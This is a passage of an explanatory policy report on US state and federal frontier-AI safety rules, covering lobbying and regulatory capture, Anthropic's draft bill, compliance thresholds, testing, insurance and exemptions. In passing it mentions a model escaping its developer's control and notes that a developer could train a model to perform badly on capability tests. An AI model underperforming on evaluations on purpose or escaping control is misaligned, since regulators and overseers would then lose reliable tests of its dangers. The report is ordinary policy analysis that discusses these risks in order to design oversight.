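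Investors who speak for start-ups have their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The last two have large budgets but small sales, which could keep them in the lowest tier of obligations. A campaign against rules that "hurt start-ups" can therefore protect laboratories with billions of dollars.

### Money in elections

Much of the political money also opposes state safety laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It campaigns for a single national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress.

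Meta set up its own groups for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future alone raised six times as much as Anthropic gave. If the leading companies mainly wanted strict rules to keep out challengers, we would expect most of the money to be on Anthropic's side. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules, and the spending fits that fear. It could also come from a sincere belief that state laws do more harm than good.

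### Anthropic's draft bill

The sharpest dispute over regulatory capture began on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Within days, people who want less regulation and people who want more had both criticised the draft.

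Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time, having sued the Pentagon in March over being labelled a national security threat. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners only. Anthropic instead disabled both models for every customer the next day, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each laboratory periodically.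 The laboratory could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the objections of David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's former AI czar. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups. A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

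This criticism would be strong if the rules relied on a compute test alone. A training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in mid-2024 and should cost less than half that now. If an evaluator charged $1 million a year, a small company could end up spending a large share of its training budget on evaluation.

But the policy framework behind the draft also has a financial test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that have trained a model above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company spokesperson said the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. If the bill kept the financial test, it would exempt nearly every start-up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the companies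 above the thresholds in June were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

The word "or" changes who is covered. The three hypothetical developers from the start, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show how:

| Developer | Must it have a safety framework under SB 53? | Under the FRONTIER Act? | Under Anthropic's June proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young laboratory: $20 million revenue, $400 million AI spending a year | No | Yes | No |
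| Software group: $2 billion revenue, $200 million AI spending | Yes | No | Only if more than $500 million of its revenue comes from AI |
| Research company: no revenue, $3 billion AI spending | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's proposal exempts the young challenger that the federal bill would cover, and it covers the rich laboratory with no sales that both other laws miss. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals. Sacks's "eventually" is still somewhat plausible, because an agency would review the framework's criteria every year, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities might be needed as training gets cheaper. Either the reviews or such a threshold could bring in smaller companies later.

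**Would it protect the laboratories?** Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. (This is also a problem for Metcalf, who wants private companies to govern AI because competition between them would discourage capture.)

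To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

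Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic said it wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. The government would also probably know little about what happens inside a laboratory beyond what it heard from an evaluator the laboratory had chosen.

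If the advocates are right, the draft favours every developer with a dangerous model over the people the model might harm. It would particularly help Anthropic, because the government had just forced two of its models offline. But lenient evaluation would help smaller challengers covered by the rules as well as the leaders, and might help the challengers more, because the fee takes a larger share of a smaller budget. The advocates therefore describe capture through weak rules, which gives little support to Sacks's worry about start-ups.

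The draft could deserve both criticisms only if it imposed weak duties on a wide range of companies. Small companies would then pay for audits that protected nobody, while the largest could cite those audits as proof of safety.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the bill's preemption language, which overrides state laws, "not precise enough". Cimino said the company would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking, but said it couldn't be so high that the government never used the power. Cimino also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

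Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a post on X in early December. He accepted that the company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that its preemption was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI.

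### Telling self-interest from sincere concern

A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so a single endorsement is weak evidence of its motives. The exemptions it supports are better evidence, because a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would try to lower the thresholds or remove the relief for small firms. Anthropic has done the reverse more than once. In 2025 it proposed to cover only companies with around $100 million in revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The revenue figure in its 2026 framework is five times as high, although California had made the same increase in the meantime.

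Anthropic looks worse when its public proposals are compared with what it asked for in private. In its June framework, it warned that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested licensing and rating evaluators and assigning them at random. The confidential draft let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic also said in the framework that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Cimino explained the difference by saying that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. A company that expects to bargain may well start from something Congress could pass, though negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get.

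The timing of a company's position can also help explain why it holds it. Hashim links the draft's narrow blocking power to Anthropic's treatment by the Trump administration. But in 2024, long before the government restricted its models, Anthropic objected to penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. This suggests that its reluctance comes at least partly from an older view about regulation, though a developer also had a commercial reason to hold that view in 2024.

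Lobbying records would be more useful if they showed which company asked for which amendment. Share prices could also help. If investors expected a strict bill to entrench the leading AI companies, those companies' shares should rise when the bill advances and fall when it stalls. This test would work poorly for Google and Meta, whose AI compliance costs are tiny relative to the rest of their business, but better for a listed company that sells little except AI.

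Amodei's waiting periods will be a good test of whether large AI companies shape safety rules in their own favour, because the effect on competition depends on who has to wait. Anthropic keeps its lead if every developer waits, but gives challengers time to catch up if only the leading laboratories do.

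## Ways to spare small developers without exempting dangerous systems

Lawmakers can ease the burden on small developers without exempting them entirely. They can change what brings a developer under the law, how quickly duties begin, who pays for the work, or which company in the supply chain has to do it. A good design lowers the fixed compliance cost, F, for small firms, keeps dangerous systems covered whoever makes them, and relies on facts that a regulator can check, but few designs do all three.

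### Triggers based on tested capability

The most direct approach is to test models and put heavy duties only on developers whose models can do something dangerous. The developer of a harmless model would pay only for the test, and low revenue wouldn't exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes a hypothetical law with such a trigger. The law would fine anyone who exported a model's weights without permission if training used more than $10 million of computing power and the model could help a beginner engineer a pathogen. To count as help, the model would have to make the beginner 50% more likely to succeed, or halve the cost, compared with using the internet alone.

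Tests like this rely heavily on human experts, which makes them expensive for a small firm. A cheap, quick screening test would help, with the full evaluation reserved for models that fail it. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, and each model costs $10,000 to screen and $500,000 to evaluate fully. If five models fail the screening, the total is $3.5 million, compared with $50 million for fully evaluating all 100. The Institute for Law & AI favours a similar sequence, with training compute as the initial filter and capability tests as a complement.

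A capability trigger can also discourage testing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings heavier duties. They also point out that such an ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure.

Lawmakers could reduce the first problem by requiring the test above a low compute threshold and having an outsider run it. Regulators can repeat the test on any public model but would need access to a secret one. A developer could still train its model to do badly on the test.

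### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to regulate by how much they spend. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They compare AI developers with banks because poor management can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers also keep changing their products, and some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a security system, or dozens of small models working together might do what no single one could.

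Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is also becoming harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The model crosses the American threshold only if regulators count both. They would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs.

A spending trigger would keep compliance costs small relative to the AI budgets of the companies it covers. The mid-sized developer's $2.5 million compliance bill would be 0.25% of the AI budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year. The trigger would also cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave in their lowest tiers. Counting planned spending could bring in a fast-growing company before it has spent the money, but regulators can't easily check a plan. Actual spending appears in a company's accounts,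 and a law can count affiliates together so that a company can't avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do this in their financial tests.

The main weakness of exempting companies with small budgets is that one may eventually build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California experts cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because these may miss important companies. The Institute for Law & AI also prefers thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures.

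Lawmakers could use both approaches for different duties. They could base yearly audit requirements on spending, which is a good guide to who can afford an audit, and use the other approach for testing requirements, because spending is a poor guide to which models need tests.

### Smaller steps and time to comply

Lawmakers can also spread the costs over several thresholds. In the earlier example, $5 million a year in new costs at $500 million in revenue created a $25 million band that a firm with a 20% profit margin would avoid. Suppose the law instead adds $1 million at $500 million and another $1 million at each of $600 million, $700 million, $800 million and $900 million. Each step creates a band only $5 million wide. The bands still add up to $25 million, so about as many firms may hold down their revenue, but none gives up more than $5 million.

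A fee that rises smoothly with revenue avoids the problem altogether. A firm that earns 20 cents on each extra dollar of revenue, for example, keeps 15 if the fee rises by 5. An audit is harder to phase in, but it could cover only a few topics at first or take place every third year. Under the 2019 bank tiers, banks bunched less below thresholds where duties tightened than below those where duties began, which suggests that such steps help.

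The FRONTIER Act's revenue test rises a hundredfold from the middle tier to the top one. Its spending test rises tenfold, so a developer that has spent $9 billion over three years has the same duties as one that has spent $1 billion. A tier between these two could require a single outside assessment of whether the developer's safety framework is adequate.

A newly covered developer also needs time to comply. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives it 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register, unless the law is less than about nine months old. This is reasonable for a company that can foresee crossing the threshold. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year, for example, takes two and a half years to spend $1 billion. The deadline is less reasonable if all the good auditors are busy. The top tier, unlike the middle tier, has some protection from this,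 because its assessment duty can't begin until a year after the government licenses the first assessor with room for a client.

Giving developers time to comply is dangerous if no obligations apply in the meantime, as with Silicon Valley Bank's delayed stress tests. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this danger because every frontier developer must already report incidents and obey emergency orders.

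### Cheaper compliance with the same standard

The FDA's fee waivers lower costs for small drug companies without lowering the standard for their drugs. A similar discount on the FRONTIER Act's registration fee would still leave AI developers with the larger costs of audits and paperwork, because the fee would cover only the cost of running the register. In the earlier estimate for a mid-sized developer, waiving its assumed $400,000 share of the regulator's costs would save 16% of its compliance bill, while subsidizing the full cost of its $1 million audit would save 40%.

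A government could fund such audits with a levy on the largest developers. It would have to choose or approve the auditor itself, because a developer that isn't paying has little reason to find a good price and may still look for a lenient auditor.

Shared templates reduce paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set formats for reports, and a common format would also make it easier to compare companies. But developers may fill in a template without thinking much about their own risks, so templates suit incident reports better than safety frameworks.

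California may go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State standards would save a small laboratory the expense of writing its own, but compulsory testing could cost it much more than it saved. If "all AI companies" includes those that adapt models for uses such as dentistry, whether the plan is proportionate will depend on the cost of testing.

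Audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit can count as evidence in a later lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle the case. A careful small firm could use an audit to win customers' trust, while small firms that skipped it would pay nothing. But a careless firm can also decline, so voluntary audits can't replace duties for dangerous systems.

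Governments can also test models themselves, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. This needn't cost the developer anything, and the developer doesn't choose the tester. The institutes' budgets and their access to unreleased models limit what they can test.

### Automated compliance

AI may reduce the cost of complying with AI laws. An article in the Network Law Review argues that language models and AI agents can do most of the work the EU AI Act requires. One example is recognising when a website's owner has refused permission to copy its content.

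*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until software could do most of the compliance work. In its pathogen example, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a suitable automated test. The test would have to be available to every covered firm, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and have false alarm and missed danger rates of no more than 1% each.

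A $10,000 test would cost only 0.1% of a $10 million training run, but its accuracy would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss. Nobody has that many, and building them would be reckless. False alarms would also be common. If five in every 1,000 models are dangerous, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten harmless models along with those five.

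The law might therefore take effect long after the danger appeared. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges this possibility and suggests that the idea will appeal more to people who worry about regulating too soon. An automatability trigger suits paperwork better, because errors there are easier to correct. AI also can't remove some burdens, such as a rule that makes a developer wait six months before publishing its weights.

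Marino and Lane describe a more ambitious system in which an "Inspector" program would check an AI product against the law and a "Mechanic" program would fix any violations it found. The Inspector would need complete and current information about the product, some of it from untrusted suppliers. Verifying this information without direct access to it is an open problem. Regulators would face the same difficulty, because a program that relies on a developer's false records will issue a false certificate.

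### Duties on the maker of the base model

Lawmakers can regulate the start-up that adapts a model, the maker of the base model, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to compare these choices.

Their main model has two players. A "generalist" makes the base model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a field such as medicine. They move in this order:

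1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both players.
2. The generalist decides whether to take part and how much to invest in performance and safety.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides whether to add more of either.
4. The players sell the product and split the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest case, each unit of safety or performance brings in one unit of revenue, which the players split equally. Investing an amount s costs s². Each player therefore chooses its safety investment to maximise

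½s − s²

which gives s = 0.25. The generalist invests 0.25, the specialist adds 0.25, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The product becomes less safe under this rule, because the generalist can save money by no longer investing in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone to sell anything.

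The table applies their equations to four sets of rules. Each player's profit is its share of revenue minus its costs, including performance.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's safety investment | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 for the specialist only | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0 |
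| 0.5 for the generalist, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A strict rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product safer, but the generalist contributes only enough to keep the specialist from dropping out. If the specialist is a start-up and the generalist is an incumbent, this is a form of entrenchment.

Setting a minimum safety level for each player can make both better off. Without these minimums, each player pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue that work brings in, so both invest too little. The specialist can't credibly promise to invest more, because it moves last and would gain by breaking the promise. The minimums make the promise binding.

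Laufer and colleagues proved that at least one weak rule will backfire whenever costs have a similar quadratic form and both players would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, backfiring still occurred when the players could bargain over their shares of revenue. Regulating only the generalist never backfired.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they pay little to prevent catastrophes, the market produces little safety even without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce it by much. The model also leaves out competition between specialists. A generalist that cut its safety work might lose customers if they could switch to another base model.

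Placing a duty on the maker of the base model can spare start-ups a lot of work. If one $10 million evaluation replaces $100,000 of testing at each of 500 start-ups, it saves $40 million. Regulators also have far fewer companies to check. But a start-up can remove a base model's safeguards through further training. This can't happen in the game, where the specialist can't reduce safety. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly address it, since an order against a model would also apply to modified versions unless the order exempted them.

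### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Insurance can give a small firm the same reason to be careful as a rich one. In the earlier example, a firm with $20 million in assets saved only $20,000 a year by complying with a $1 million duty. Suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the whole $1 billion loss, and the duty cuts the annual risk from three in a thousand to two in a thousand. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the annual premium falls from $3 million to $2 million, which saves the firm enough to pay for the duty.

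Insurance doesn't lower costs for small developers. A $2 million premium would take a tenth of a $20 million budget, on top of the cost of the duty itself. The case for insurance is that premiums depend on danger rather than company size, and that regulators can easily check whether a company has a valid policy.

The insurer must also be able to judge the risk. In Texas, insurers used drillers' safety records when pricing bonds. Insurers have no comparable records of AI catastrophes, so they might charge careful and careless laboratories the same premium, which would then be another fixed cost. They would probably also cap their payouts, and a developer that couldn't pay for losses above the cap would have little reason to worry about them.

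A bond has a similar limit. If the firm with $20 million in assets also posted a $100 million bond, complying would still save it only $120,000 a year, far less than the cost of the duty.

Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors could lose their licences for poor work but would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade more organisations to become assessors, which should lower prices. But unlike an insurer, an assessor that missed a danger wouldn't have to pay for the resulting harm.

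### Who can change the thresholds

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends making definitions quick and easy to update.

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and it must consider federal and international thresholds. The department can recommend higher or lower thresholds but can't change them itself.

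The law also directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest training runs grow, this probably means raising the compute threshold. The law would then stop covering last year's models, although they would be just as dangerous as before.

Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would have to review them at least every two years and publish its decision on whether to raise them. Yet the bill also requires the regulator to set each threshold so that the law covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to take into account more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

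With g again as the yearly fall in required compute, a threshold of T after t years allows the same ability as a run of

T × gᵗ

operations today. The table uses Epoch AI's best guess of 10 for g.

| What happens to the 10^26 threshold | Level after two years | Operations needed today for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| It rises fivefold a year, like the largest training runs | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^29 |
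| It falls tenfold a year | 10^24 | 10^26 |

As long as g is above 1, a rule that only lets the regulator raise the threshold can't stop increasingly capable models from falling below it each year, and it can widen the gap. If the regulator raised the threshold too far, Congress would probably have to lower it.

A good argument for a threshold that can rise but not fall is that it assures start-ups and university laboratories that officials won't suddenly include them. A run of 10^24 operations would cost about $260,000 today and perhaps $120,000 in two years, so a threshold lowered that far, with the same duties attached, would cover these smaller developers.

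The law could set a lower compute threshold for light duties, such as a screening test and incident reports, while reserving frameworks and audits for companies that spend a lot. The revenue and spending thresholds could still rise with inflation. The bill already requires at least 180 days' notice before an increase takes effect. Requiring the same notice before a decrease would give small developers time to prepare.

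### Exemptions for open-weight and academic developers

In summer 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight AI. They argued that downloadable models strengthen competition and give users more control, and asked governments for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that open developers should face some regulation, with duties that match what they know and control. He gives the example of a California law that requires makers of operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain versions of the free operating system Linux may have no user accounts through which to do this. Legislators revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

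The same exemption would be too broad for frontier AI. A regulator can't judge a model's capabilities from its licence, which only covers what people may do with the model. A company could also avoid its safety duties by publishing its model's weights.

Slater's principle leads to a narrower exemption. A developer would still have to test its model and protect the weights before release, while it controls them, but it wouldn't have to monitor how people use downloaded copies, which it can't do. At $500,000, a full evaluation before release would add about 2% to the cost of a $26 million training run.

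The hardest case is a duty to shut a model down. The report that the Governor of California announced in November recommends that companies have verified ways to do this. A developer can switch off its own service but not copies on other people's computers. Extending the duty to those copies would in effect ban open-weight models, but excluding them would leave the duty useless against a dangerous model that was already public. Testing before publication matters more for these models because the developer may be unable to withdraw them afterwards.

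The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification". If the release requires a new risk assessment, the developer must publish a new transparency report. Release is a sensible time for a check, but developers in the lowest tier can publish the report without having tested the model.

Academic developers have a stronger claim to financial relief, because they have little money and often publish work that helps everyone. New York's exemption for academic research probably removes little protection today, since few universities can spend $26 million on one training run. But if chip prices keep falling at the recent rate, the same run will cost about $3.5 million in five years. Thieves who want a model's weights would steal them from a university as readily as from a company. A company might also move a risky project to a university partner to use the exemption.

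Universities could get free audits and simpler forms instead of an exemption, and would still have to secure their models and report incidents. Public computing power would make these duties easier to enforce. California plans a public cluster called CalCompute, and a framework for creating it is due by January 2027, according to the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. The cluster's operator could measure how much computing power each project used and require a safety test before releasing a large model's weights to the researchers. A small laboratory would get access to chips and a test it couldn't otherwise afford, and the state wouldn't have to rely on the laboratory's own figures.
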